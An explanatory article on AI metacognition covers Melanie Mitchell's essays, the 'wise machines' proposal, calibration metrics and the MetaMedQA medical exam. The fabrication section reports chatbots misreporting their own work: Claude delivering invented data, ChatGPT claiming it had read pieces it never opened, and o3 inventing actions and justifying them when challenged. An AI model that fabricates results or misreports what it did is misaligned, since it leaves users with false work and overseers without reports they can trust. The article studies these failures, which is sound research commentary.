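# Melanie Mitchell and cognitive scientists on whether AI systems have metacognition

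## What metacognition is, and what Melanie Mitchell says AI systems lack

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking and adjust it in response. People use it when they can't recall a name but judge that it will come back if they wait, or when they reread a contract because the first reading left them unsure. Psychologists began measuring this ability in the 1960s, in studies of memory, and have since looked for it in infants, monkeys and rats. More recently, researchers have looked for it in large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots and agents, which learn by predicting text.

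The practical question is whether an AI system can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose is more dangerous if it sounds certain than if it flags the dose as doubtful. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has argued in essays, columns and interviews that current systems are weak at this. How strong her case is depends a lot on which metacognitive ability is being discussed.

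### Monitoring and control

The standard account of metacognition comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a chapter on how people manage their own memory. It splits thinking into two levels. At the object level, a person does the task itself, such as learning a list of words. The meta-level keeps a running model of how the task is going. Information flows up to the meta-level through monitoring and back down through control, which can start, continue or end an action. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, where listening is monitoring and speaking is control. A caller who only speaks learns nothing about the other end, so a system that controls its thinking also needs monitoring.

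Their running example is a student preparing for an exam. She decides how well she needs to know each item, studies it for a while, and judges how well she knows it now. If she judges that she is short of her target, she picks a method and studies more; otherwise she moves on. She can follow this process exactly and still do badly if her judgement is wrong. In an experiment by Nelson and a colleague, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test, but they recalled 49% of the items. If they followed the instructions, their control was fine but their monitoring was badly off. This result is a useful comparison when machines do poorly.

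Proust's encyclopedia entry *Metacognition* (2025) describes a long dispute over what metacognition requires. One camp holds that uncertainty counts as metacognitive only if the creature forms a judgement about its own uncertainty. The other camp also accepts feelings, such as the sense that a word is on the tip of the tongue, and so grants metacognition to animals and infants. At 20 months, toddlers turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, well before they can talk about what they know.

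AI researchers mostly avoid this dispute by looking at what a system can do. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list metacognition as one of ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. They define it as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them, without specifying the underlying mechanism. They also report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, so there is little data to support sweeping claims in either direction.

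### Three signals from a model

Researchers cannot ask an LLM how it feels about an answer and take the reply on trust. They have three things to look at.

**Token probability** is the most direct measure of a model's confidence. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell gives the example of "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which "deserved" should receive a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can treat the probability of the letter "B" as the model's confidence in option B. Free text is harder to interpret because the same claim can be worded in many ways, and the probability is spread across them.

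**Stated confidence** is a number or phrase in the answer itself, such as "I am 90% sure". Psychologists also collect such reports from people. Nelson and Narens treated people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, and studied the reports, including their distortions. A model's "90%" should be treated the same way, as behaviour to compare with results.

A language model's internal probabilities can reflect knowledge that its explicit answers do not. Mitchell cites an example from a 2024 study by Hu and Frank in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of her keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The internal probabilities of several small language models showed that they could tell which sentences were grammatical, but the same models did poorly when asked directly to judge grammaticality.

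**Abstention** means declining to answer, such as by choosing "I don't know". Of these signals, it is the closest to control, because the system acts on its doubt. Animal researchers rely on it because a monkey cannot state its confidence as a percentage. Three-year-olds also pass a version of the test. They did better on memory questions they chose to answer than on those they opted out of, as a later forced-choice round showed. But Proust recounts that critics of the early animal studies pointed out that an animal can learn to avoid a type of question it has been punished for, without any monitoring. Later experiments had to rule that out. The same doubt applies to a chatbot whose developers have trained it to decline certain topics, and to any exam that scores models on when they decline, such as the medical test MetaMedQA.

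### Calibration and discrimination

A researcher who has a confidence value for each answer can check both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. Discrimination, also called metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

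Suppose a model answers N questions. Let cᵢ be its confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

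ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and 0 is a perfect score.

AUROC2 measures discrimination. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC2 is the chance that the right one received the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC2 = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. The "2" refers to a second-order judgement, which is about an answer rather than about the world.

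The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. It responds to calibration and discrimination together, and also to how many answers are right in the first place.

Two invented models show how far these can diverge. Model A gives 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80 of 100 right. Model B gets 60 of 100 right, and gives 95% confidence to each right answer and 90% to each wrong one.

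| | Right answers | ECE | AUROC2 | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 60 of 100 | 0.33 | 1.0 | about 0.33 |

For Model A, the Brier sum is 80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8² = 16, which divided by 100 gives 0.16. For Model B, the sum is 60 × 0.05² + 40 × 0.9² = 32.55. Model B's average confidence is 93%, but it is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.33 if both confidence values fall in one bin. If they fall in separate bins, the ECE rises to 0.39, so the choice of bins can noticeably change a figure that people quote to two decimal places.

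Model A looks excellent on calibration, but its confidence ratings don't help a user find its 20 mistakes. It need not monitor anything, since a fixed label of "80% reliable" would be just as informative. Model B is very overconfident, yet a user who accepts only answers above 92% gets 60 right ones and no wrong ones. Someone with an answer key could also repair Model B from outside by reading its 95% as "right" and its 90% as "wrong", but no such reinterpretation would fix Model A. So the complaint that a model does not know when it is wrong can mean bad calibration or bad discrimination, and bad discrimination is much more serious.

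### From understanding to reasoning

Mitchell's publications include a 2005 paper for a symposium on metacognition in computation and the 2025 proposal to build "wise" machines, which she co-authored. Her recent public argument, though, grew out of the broader question of whether LLMs understand the language they produce.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) present both sides of the debate over whether AI models understand language in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*. They cite a 2022 survey in which 480 researchers responded to the claim that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense; 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer lean toward the doubters, and their best evidence comes from a test in which a model had to pick the statement consistent with an argument. BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans,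 but a research group then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to give the answer away. When the group removed those cues, BERT did roughly no better than random guessing.

Their paper mentions metacognition in half a sentence. They write that humanlike understanding rests on concepts, which include mental models of "one's own internal state" as well as of outside things. They did not test for such self-models, and left open the possibility that LLMs understand in some new, nonhuman way.

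By March 2025 the debate had moved to reasoning models, which are LLMs with extra training that makes them produce a long chain of intermediate text before an answer. Mitchell wrote about them in a column for *Science*, which the blog post *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025) quotes at length. She observed that people reason in many ways, using memorised steps, rules of thumb, analogies and occasionally real deduction. In the models, "reasoning" seemed to mean generating plausible-sounding steps. She called the models' results on mathematics, science and coding tests undeniably impressive, but thought their robustness was largely untested, especially on problems without a clear answer.

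One detail in that column is slight evidence that AI systems do have some metacognition. Mitchell explains that a reasoning model may generate many chains of thought, have a second model rate each one, and return the highest-rated one. In Nelson and Narens's scheme, the rating is a form of monitoring and the selection is a form of control, at least if the two models count as one system. How well this works depends on whether the ratings separate good chains from bad ones, which is again a question of discrimination.

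### Fabrication: not knowing and not saying

Mitchell wrote about chatbots that make things up in a July 2025 column for *Science*, whose opening appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Why AI chatbots lie to us*. The column begins with a colleague who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to collect data from a website. Claude wrote a program for the job and delivered perfectly formatted results, all of them invented. When the colleague asked why, Claude apologised and explained that the site had not provided the data.

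Mitchell (2025), in *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎*, the column's Chinese version, also describes a writer who asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her pieces to send to a literary agent. She supplied links, and ChatGPT praised every piece. When she asked whether it had really read them, it said it had read every word and quoted striking sentences that appear in none of them. After more questions, it replied that it could not read the pieces and had only pretended to.

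Mitchell is wary of explaining this by humanlike motives and offers two other causes. First, training on vast amounts of human text makes a model continue in whatever role the prompt sets up. Second, developers then train the model towards answers that people rate highly. People like answers that are polite, encouraging and in agreement with them, so the model may learn to fabricate work rather than report that it failed.

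The second cause is a fault of reporting, which is easy to confuse with a fault of monitoring. Perhaps the failed download registered somewhere in Claude's processing, and the model produced a table anyway because its training had rewarded finished work. Or perhaps the failure never registered. The user sees the same fake table either way, but a reporting fault calls for training that rewards candour, while a monitoring fault calls for better monitoring. Claude's apology is weak evidence of a reporting fault, since Claude could give the correct explanation as soon as someone asked. But the question already implied that the data were fake, and in the ChatGPT exchange, ChatGPT answered the writer's questions first with a yes and then with a no. A fairer test would give a model many tasks, let some of them fail, ask after each one whether it had succeeded, and compute AUROC2 on the replies.

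AI models do not always admit a fault when asked a follow-up question. Mitchell quotes a team that tested a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that the model often made up actions it claimed to have taken to meet a request, then gave elaborate justifications when users challenged it. Such replies do not show whether the model failed to recognize that it had made up the actions or recognized this but did not say so.

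### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell's plainest statement on confidence is in the Yale Review essay, where she writes that AI systems "lack a sense of when they should be confident or uncertain" about an answer. The remark is part of a broader argument about "jagged intelligence", meaning abilities that are superb on one problem and surprisingly poor on a similar one. Neither the essay nor the interview she gave that summer relies on the word "metacognition". In the NeurIPS write-up, the word appears in a quotation from other scholars, who list metacognition among the things a mathematics benchmark leaves out.

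Her main example of brittleness is a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. How many does he have? The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. Mitchell reports that all the models Apple tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems.

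This is limited evidence about confidence. The study dates from 2025, so its models are old by the standards of the field. More importantly, Mitchell describes how well the models did but not how confident they were. A model that solved the original problem with 95% confidence and failed the kiwi problem with 55% confidence would be brittle but still have decent metacognition. A remark elsewhere in the essay is more relevant to her claim. Chatbots write summaries of nonexistent books that sound as confident as their accurate summaries of real ones. This is a failure of discrimination, at least in tone, though token probabilities might still have distinguished the two.

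AI has also proved major open results in mathematics since then. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the debate and reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Several researchers concede in the essay that negative findings, especially on smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems. The kiwi example should not be cited without acknowledging these developments.

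Still, correct proofs alone, however many, can't show whether a system knows when it is wrong. Testing that requires looking at its wrong answers and how confident it was in them. Mitchell comes close to saying so in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the August interview with the mathematician Steven Strogatz. She recalls EURISKO, an early program that generated hundreds of mathematical ideas and left a human to pick out the few good ones. She then raises a question about monitoring, though she doesn't call it that, when she wonders how many wrong paths the model went down before finding the unit distance proof and "how it figured out that it was on the right path".

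Outsiders can't easily answer it. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, and it has kept the raw chains of its reasoning models private since 2024. Even the raw text might mislead. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that such text improves results but need not reflect what goes on inside the model, and that much of it can be removed without harm. One 2025 study of open reasoning models found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answer. In an earlier experiment, strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. So when a line in a chain of thought reads like someone catching a mistake, a reader cannot tell from the words whether it is a real correction.

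### Competence and performance

In the August interview, Mitchell uses an old distinction from psychology and linguistics between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is what shows up on a test. A student who understands the material may still freeze in the exam, while one who has memorised a textbook solution may do well until the problem changes slightly. Mitchell worries mostly about the second case in AI systems, though she grants that tests can also understate a machine's ability.

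Mitchell gives the example of a chatbot that can write a coherent, even beautiful, short story but often fails in weird ways when asked questions about it. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* also reports research finding that LLMs can generate content without understanding it. Mitchell's example concerns comprehension, and would bear on metacognition if the chatbot were as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but she doesn't discuss that.

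In experiments Mitchell describes in the NeurIPS write-up, her group gave people and three reasoning models puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms one coloured grid into another, and asked them to produce the new grid and state the rule. When they got the grid right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. In the remaining cases, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples by a shortcut, such as using the numbers that stood for colours, so scoring the grids alone would have overstated the models' ability.

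The same study also found that the rule a model stated, right or wrong, almost always matched the grid it went on to produce. So the models described what they were doing fairly accurately, even when they were doing the wrong thing. This more favourable result tends to get less attention. Mitchell treats such self-reports as only a first approximation to the mechanism. When her group showed the puzzles as images, the models sometimes stated the correct rule but produced the wrong grid, for example by misjudging its size.

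A model's stated confidence can mislead in the same two ways. Its token probabilities may contain usable information about its errors that it expresses badly when asked for a percentage, much as Hu and Frank's small models did with grammar. Or it may have learned to attach "80%" to every answer, like Model A, and look well calibrated without monitoring itself at all. Experiments that compare human and model confidence have to account for both possibilities.

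Janna Levin, the co-host of the Quanta Magazine episode, made its bluntest remark about self-knowledge, not Mitchell. Relaying what other scientists had told her, Levin said that an AI cannot reflect on itself accurately. She had just said much the same of people, using herself as the example: she could not explain how she was putting together the sentence she was speaking.

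## The proposal to build "wise" machines

Mitchell addresses metacognition directly in *Imagining and building wise machines*, a paper she wrote with ten other researchers. The paper, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, was published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, after a first preprint in November 2024. Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann, psychologists at the University of Waterloo, led the group, which includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Nick Chater. The researchers argue that AI systems have become smarter without becoming wiser, and that they mainly lack a certain kind of metacognition. The article is an opinion piece with no new experiments, so its case depends on other people's studies and on an analogy with human wisdom.

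### Problems that don't come from a textbook

Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as the abilities people use on intractable problems, which don't yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," they write, because every problem would have a correct answer and the information needed to find it would be at hand.

Some problems are hard because of the goals involved. Two values may have no common scale, or a decision may change what the person wants, as becoming a parent often does. Other problems are hard because nobody can put sensible probabilities on the outcomes. There may be too many outcomes to list, small initial differences may grow into large ones, or the underlying process may keep changing. The situation may also lie far outside past experience, which AI researchers call "out-of-distribution". Still other problems have a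 best answer, but finding it would take more computing than is feasible.

The paper's most developed example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history than she does. The paper classes her situation as out-of-distribution. In *Summary*, a mostly sympathetic post about the paper on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, a contributor objected that "intractable" is a strong word for the situation of a doctor who puts her ego aside and asks for help. Grossmann replied, in correspondence quoted in the post, that the group had debated the term for a while and had chosen its examples chiefly to show the benefits of metacognition.

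Daphne's question has a right answer that later tests may reveal, so psychologists could score her confidence the way they score a student's. They could not do this for Willa, another character in the article, who tells her quarrelling children to compromise over money for the sake of their relationship. No later test will show whether she weighed the money against the relationship correctly.

### Daphne's decision, step by step

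Daphne needs object-level strategies, which are methods for solving the problem itself. Some are heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "trust your judgement". Others are narratives, or mental models of how a situation arose and may unfold. She also uses formal tools, such as an algorithm that scores a patient's risk. She has difficulty because her many strategies can conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost".

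Metacognition manages these strategies through three processes. Input-seeking finds the information a strategy needs, conflict resolution picks a strategy when several conflict, and outcome monitoring checks that the result is plausible. These processes apply Nelson and Narens's scheme of monitoring and control to choosing a method instead of memorising a list.

Johnson and colleagues then name six skills that serve these processes, and call them perspectival metacognition because they involve coordinating different perspectives. The term comes from earlier research on people: Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, were already criticising a model of wisdom that relied on it. Daphne uses four of the skills:

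- She recognises that she does not understand the patient's symptoms, so her usual methods don't fit (intellectual humility).
- She calls her colleague and gets new information (perspective seeking).
- She considers whether something unusual about this patient makes his expertise less relevant (context adaptability). This helps her choose between "trust your judgement" and "trust knowledgeable experts".
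- She adopts his view (epistemic deference).

The other two skills are scenario flexibility, which means imagining several ways events could go, and viewpoint balancing, which means recognising and integrating competing interests. The paper's example of outcome monitoring is Willa, who would question her usual advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. Daphne's equivalent would be to check that the patient responds to treatment as the new diagnosis predicts.

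Even if Daphne is willing to defer, she won't call for advice unless she notices that a case is beyond her expertise. She must also be selective, because a cardiologist who consulted a colleague about every patient would look humble without monitoring herself at all. So at least one of the perspectival skills, humility, depends on the ordinary kind of monitoring that researchers already test.

### What the authors grant, and what they infer

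Johnson and colleagues accept that LLMs have rudimentary metacognition. Models can sort maths problems by the procedure that solves them and, on easier problems, can judge whether a step went in the right direction. They do well on tests of how to behave in fairly unambiguous situations. Some can decide when to stop searching for an answer, and in some experiments models can monitor and control some of their own neural activations.

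Researchers have also added metacognition from outside. Most use prompts, such as requests for step-by-step reasoning or the question "could you be wrong?". Others add modules. The MIRROR system separates a "thinker", which writes an inner monologue, from a "talker", which uses it to respond to the user. Another system, MUSE, estimates how likely it is to succeed at a task.

The authors counter with studies in which models invent answers instead of admitting ignorance and misjudge their goals, their capabilities and the strength of their evidence. *Summary* illustrates misjudged capabilities with models that state they can access real-time information or act in the physical world.

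The authors conclude that perspectival metacognition is "the current weak link" for wise AI. Their stated reason is that researchers have studied it less than object-level strategies. That doesn't follow, because a skill that has been studied little could be strong or weak. The failures they cite are also mostly failures of ordinary monitoring, such as checking one's memory or reasoning, which they distinguish from perspectival metacognition. When a chatbot makes up a reference, it fails at a task with a clear right answer, which is little evidence of how well it would balance the interests of Willa's children.

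Johnson and colleagues made a larger claim in the abstract of their 2024 preprint, where they traced AI's failures in robustness, explainability, cooperation and safety to "one overarching failure: AI systems lack wisdom". In the 2026 abstract they write that AI systems "particularly struggle" with this type of metacognition. The newer claim is better because researchers could test it by comparing models on tasks that do and don't need perspectival skills. But in the body of the final article, they still write that deficits in wisdom "underlie" all four kinds of failure. A single root cause seems unlikely. A model can fail on a new problem because it lacks a fact, and it is opaque partly because its computation involves billions of numbers, which would be just as hard to interpret in a wiser model.

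### Robustness, cooperation and explanation

The authors expect wiser AI to be more consistent across similar questions, less biased, and better at handling unfamiliar situations. They are most convincing on the last of these. A system that noticed it was on unfamiliar ground could lower its confidence or ask for help, as Daphne does. On bias, they imagine a system that reflects on its training data, finds the gaps and corrects for them. But an LLM in use normally can't inspect its training data and has only what training left in its weights. On consistency, *Summary* doubts that anyone knows how strong the effect would be.

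Cooperation requires an agent to understand its partners, judge what they tell it and make credible promises. People have object-level strategies for these tasks, such as checking whether a source has been right before, and metacognition helps when the cues conflict. It could also stop an AI system from overestimating how much its human partner can follow. Metacognition would do less to make the system's promises credible. Human promises are credible partly because breaking them brings shame, guilt and a bad reputation, and better monitoring of its own thinking would not give an AI system any of these.

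On explainability, the article describes two views of human introspection without choosing between them. In the classical view, people observe their reasons. Daphne consciously recognises her ignorance, which causes her to call her colleague, and she can later report that reason accurately. A machine built the same way would only need to select which of its observations to report.

Chater defends the opposite view in his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*. He argues that the mind has no hidden reasons for introspection to find. People see what they have decided and then infer a likely cause, as they would with someone else's behaviour. On this view, Daphne's account of why she called is an inference and may be wrong. This doesn't rule out metacognition. Cash and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, point out that people can judge their own performance from cues, such as how hard the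 material is or where a word came in a list, without direct access to their own mental processes.

The two views imply different machines. If Chater is right, an AI system needs an extra process that composes a useful account of its own actions. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current systems already seem to work this way, but that a wise system's explanations would also have to fit its past behaviour and constrain what it does next. Researchers can test this last condition. If a medical AI explains that it asked for a second opinion because the patient's history was incomplete, it should ask again when the next history is incomplete, but not when it is complete.

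The final article cites evidence that models make up explanations that don't match their underlying reasoning, even when prompted to reflect. The authors still expect wise AI to be more explainable because, they argue, all theories treat metacognition as necessary for justifying decisions. Even if it is necessary, it is not sufficient, since a system that knows why it acted can still misreport its reasons.

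### Ways of reasoning instead of fixed values

The authors think the main safety risk for now is systems that fail, such as a shoddy surgical robot or a biased parole algorithm. Calibrated confidence and self-monitoring would help prevent such failures. The authors' more contentious proposal concerns AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The classic worry is a powerful system with a badly specified goal, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the Earth into paper clips.

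In 2024, Johnson and colleagues raised three objections to aligning AI with values: people disagree about what AI should do, norms differ across cultures, and today's norms may be wrong, so building them into machines could stall moral progress. They doubted that such alignment was feasible or even desirable, and suggested aligning AI with good metacognitive strategies instead. By 2026 they had softened this position, writing that wise reasoning might be needed "in addition to or perhaps instead of" alignment. They also want institutions such as governments and markets to channel what AI systems do, as they already do with people.

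Their example is a bias towards inaction, where the system does not take an action that might cause harm according to one of several conflicting human norms. The system needs metacognition to identify those norms and to avoid being overconfident about them.

The example still depends on value judgments. Someone must decide which norms are on the list, what counts as harm, and why doing nothing is the safe default when a patient needs treatment. Viewpoint balancing has the same problem, because a system must first settle whose interests count, including whether future people and animals do, and how much weight each gets. These are among the questions that the authors say alignment can't answer. *Summary* suggests that people may agree more about metacognitive strategies than about values, but still expects enough disagreement to make this a challenge. That seems right. Most cultures would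 support "Find out what others know before you decide." They would also support "Give each party's interests their due," but the agreement would end once someone had to apply it.

In Grossmann's own research on people, metacognition and morality are separate parts of wisdom. The common wisdom model, which he and other wisdom researchers published in 2020, has two components, perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations. Grossmann and colleagues later answered commentaries on how the two relate. The proposal for machines develops the first component at length but offers mostly hope that the second will come with it.

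### Whether concern for others comes with it

People with wise metacognition are more oriented towards the common good, including cooperation, and the authors suggest that wise AI might be too. One possible reason they give is that looking after the common good may be the best policy even for selfish people when they meet the same partners repeatedly or have a reputation to protect.

That reason is weakest for the AI systems that worry alignment researchers most, because a system powerful enough to take what it wants would have little to lose from a bad reputation. A simpler explanation of the human finding is that most people already have some sympathy for others, so considering another person's point of view moves them. A fraudster also considers the victim's point of view, but uses it to exploit the victim. The human data don't show what perspective seeking does in an agent that starts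 without sympathy.

*Summary* makes a related objection from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and sees no reason why wisdom should be an exception. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar argument about intelligence. It defines wisdom as the function that questions whether a goal is worth pursuing, and concludes that designers must install it because a capable system will not develop it on its own. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats concern for others as a separate ingredient, and proposes to build "boundless care" into AI systems directly, for instance by training on their chains of thought.

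Accurate self-awareness could even do harm by making it easier to deceive others, according to *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) suggests that more reasoning may also make AI more selfish, based on a comparison of models with and without built-in reasoning in six economic games on cooperation and punishment. These results don't refute Johnson and colleagues, because reasoning at length is not the same as reasoning wisely. A similar experiment could test their proposal by prompting or training one version of a model to seek other perspectives, leaving another version unchanged, and comparing how much each gives when nobody will find out.

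Mitchell and her coauthors ask what would happen if wise AI turned out badly. They concede that building it would be riskier than halting all AI progress, but think it clearly better than the status quo, in which capabilities advance quickly without wise metacognition. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to do nothing, but it doesn't show that perspectival skills should come before simpler ones, such as knowing when an answer is a guess.

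### The squirrel and the training run

The paper argues by analogy with human wisdom that experience alone is unlikely to give a machine this kind of metacognition. It tentatively suggests that people learn most object-level strategies from experience, while evolution built metacognitive abilities into the brain. The paper presents this view as a starting point and acknowledges that culture and self-reflection also matter. Ordinary training rewards a model's outputs and not its reasoning, so the model may learn to copy a wise person's decisions, or to please its judges for the wrong reasons.

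But natural selection also works on outputs, because it depends on whether animals survive and reproduce, and only indirectly on how they think. If it produced metacognition, as the authors believe, then rewarding results can produce it too, given enough time and a suitable starting point. An LLM's training, which sets billions of connections from scratch, may resemble evolution more than one person's schooling. Only their worry about verification survives this objection, since developers may be unable to tell which strategies their training has selected.

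The evidence from people doesn't settle the matter either. Grossmann and colleagues (2021) found that people who practiced reflecting on their lives in the third person reasoned more wisely afterward than people who used the first person or got no instruction about pronouns. But *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* cites research in which adolescents had difficulty learning metacognition through prompts. And even if training improves an ability people already have, that can't show whether training would create the ability in a machine.

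The authors also argue that the architecture of current models may keep them from human-level metacognition however much they are trained, just as no amount of listening will teach a squirrel to talk. While an LLM computes its next token, later layers of the network send nothing back to earlier ones. The model also has no explicit plan, although the authors note that models do some planning, for instance when they rhyme.

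This is accurate for a single token but understates what happens over thousands of them. Each token becomes input for the next, so a reasoning model can write down a step, process it again and replace it. The text provides the feedback that the layers lack. Elsewhere, the article calls step-by-step prompting metacognitive, which is inconsistent with treating one-way processing as a barrier in principle. Long reasoning makes the squirrel a poor comparison, but it doesn't prove that models have metacognition, because a written "wait, that's wrong" may not be a real correction.

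Their proposals for training are more useful than the analogy. One is to train a model first to recognise when a situation calls for, say, intellectual humility, and then to show it. Another is to have the model state its strategy along with its answer and reward it only when both are right. This would avoid rewarding lucky guesses, but it would still reward a model for naming the expected strategy even if that strategy didn't produce the answer. The authors worry about this kind of mismatch between explanation and reasoning.

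They also list changes to the design of AI systems, and call these more speculative:

- checkpoints that pause the system when its confidence falls below a set threshold, so that it tries again or looks for outside verification
- reliability scores for sources, which drop when a source keeps leading to errors
- a controller that chooses among strategies, with a separate auditor to look for contradictions
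- spoken-aloud accounts of the system's metacognitive reasoning, for users to inspect
- debates between independently trained systems before an answer becomes final
- offline periods in which the system replays earlier work and updates its calibration

The checkpoints and offline periods don't require a theory of wisdom, and engineers could judge them with existing measures of calibration and discrimination. The researchers' next steps include working with industry on computational models of human wisdom, according to *How to make wise AI systems*, the University of Waterloo's statement about the paper.

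### How anyone would know

Most existing tests of AI metacognition measure whether a system's confidence is calibrated. Johnson and colleagues credit these tests with well-developed methods that work even on animals and can separate how well a subject does a task from how well it judges its own performance. But the tests usually use well-defined laboratory problems, and the researchers want to know how a system handles messy ones.

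"Imagining and Building Wise Machines" proposes basing tests for AI on existing tests of wise reasoning in people. In those tests, a person reads about a social dilemma or a choice between values that have no common scale, then reflects on what should happen next. Trained raters score the reflection against preset criteria. For AI, the scenarios would need to be new, so that a model can't rely on answers in its training data, and detailed enough to resemble real life. Some should concern the AI system's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Other models could score the answers if their scores agreed with those of human raters.

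*Summary* raises the concern that models would learn to apply metacognition in a shallow way that satisfies the raters. This is a serious risk with systems whose training rewards text that people like, since a chatbot can easily write that there are many sides to a question. *Architectural Wisdom* similarly warns that a model trained on human deliberation may pick up reasoning that looks wise but fails under adversarial pressure. *Summary* also suggests that wise people may sometimes know what to do without being able to explain it, so scoring their explanations would miss their wisdom. Grossmann answered that most definitions of wisdom don't centre on intuition, and that he had found, across a wide range of countries, that most cultures associate wise decisions chiefly with deliberation. His answer is about what people call wise, and doesn't settle whether the best decisions come with good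 explanations.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* offers a useful standard for such tests. Before building a test of a mental ability, researchers should spell out what the ability is and is not, and how behaviour should change when they vary the conditions. Johnson and colleagues have done much of the first part with their six skills. For the second, Daphne suggests giving a model pairs of cases that are identical except that the junior colleague knows the patient's history in one and has never met the patient in the other. A model with context adaptability should defer only in the first case, while a model that has just learned to sound humble will defer in both.

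## A medical exam that tests whether models know their limits

Daphne asked for help because she noticed that the case was beyond her. Griot, Hemptinne, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel built an exam called MetaMedQA to test whether LLMs recognize questions they can't answer reliably. They concluded that the models do not in their January 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. Newer models do much better on parts of the exam, but their scores for answering that they don't know vary so widely that the wording of the prompt may affect the scores more than the choice of model does.

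### How the exam works

MetaMedQA has 1,373 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each has four ordinary options, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports that the correct choice is one of the four ordinary options in 1,096 questions, "None of the above" in 115, and "I don't know or cannot answer" in the remaining 162, which have no answer. One hundred of those 162 questions are about the Glianorex, an organ that Griot's group made up.

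The exam therefore gives two scores besides accuracy. Missing-answer recall is how often a model picks "None of the above" when it should, and unknown-answer recall is how often it picks "I don't know or cannot answer" when it should.

Hills (2025) reports in *Could you be wrong* that the best model, GPT-4o, recognised the limits of its knowledge on only 6 of the 162 unanswerable questions (3.7%). It did far better at recognising when the correct answer was missing from the options, with a recall of 46.1%. Its overall accuracy was 73.3%.

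One of the Glianorex questions asks which of four people is most likely to have "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder", given various risk factors "as described", but it includes no description. Option A is a man with a strong family history of the disorder and a known genetic risk, while the woman in option B has neither. A student who had never heard of the disorder might well choose A, because most exams don't penalize guessing. So a model that picks A may not have noticed that the disorder is fictional, or it may have noticed and guessed anyway. The exam can't distinguish these cases, just as a fabricated table doesn't show whether a chatbot noticed that its download had failed.

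### "Could you be wrong?"

In July 2025, Thomas Hills, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, gave this question to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. ChatGPT chose A and justified it by analogy with real medicine. Hills then asked, "could you be wrong?" ChatGPT replied that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional, since the standard diagnostic manuals don't list it.

ChatGPT's training data might have mentioned the Glianorex, so Hills invented another disease, Clapzym Morphistic Disorder. ChatGPT also identified that one as fictional. Hills ran each of the paper's main examples more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Hills's explanation is that an LLM can evaluate a thought only after writing it down.

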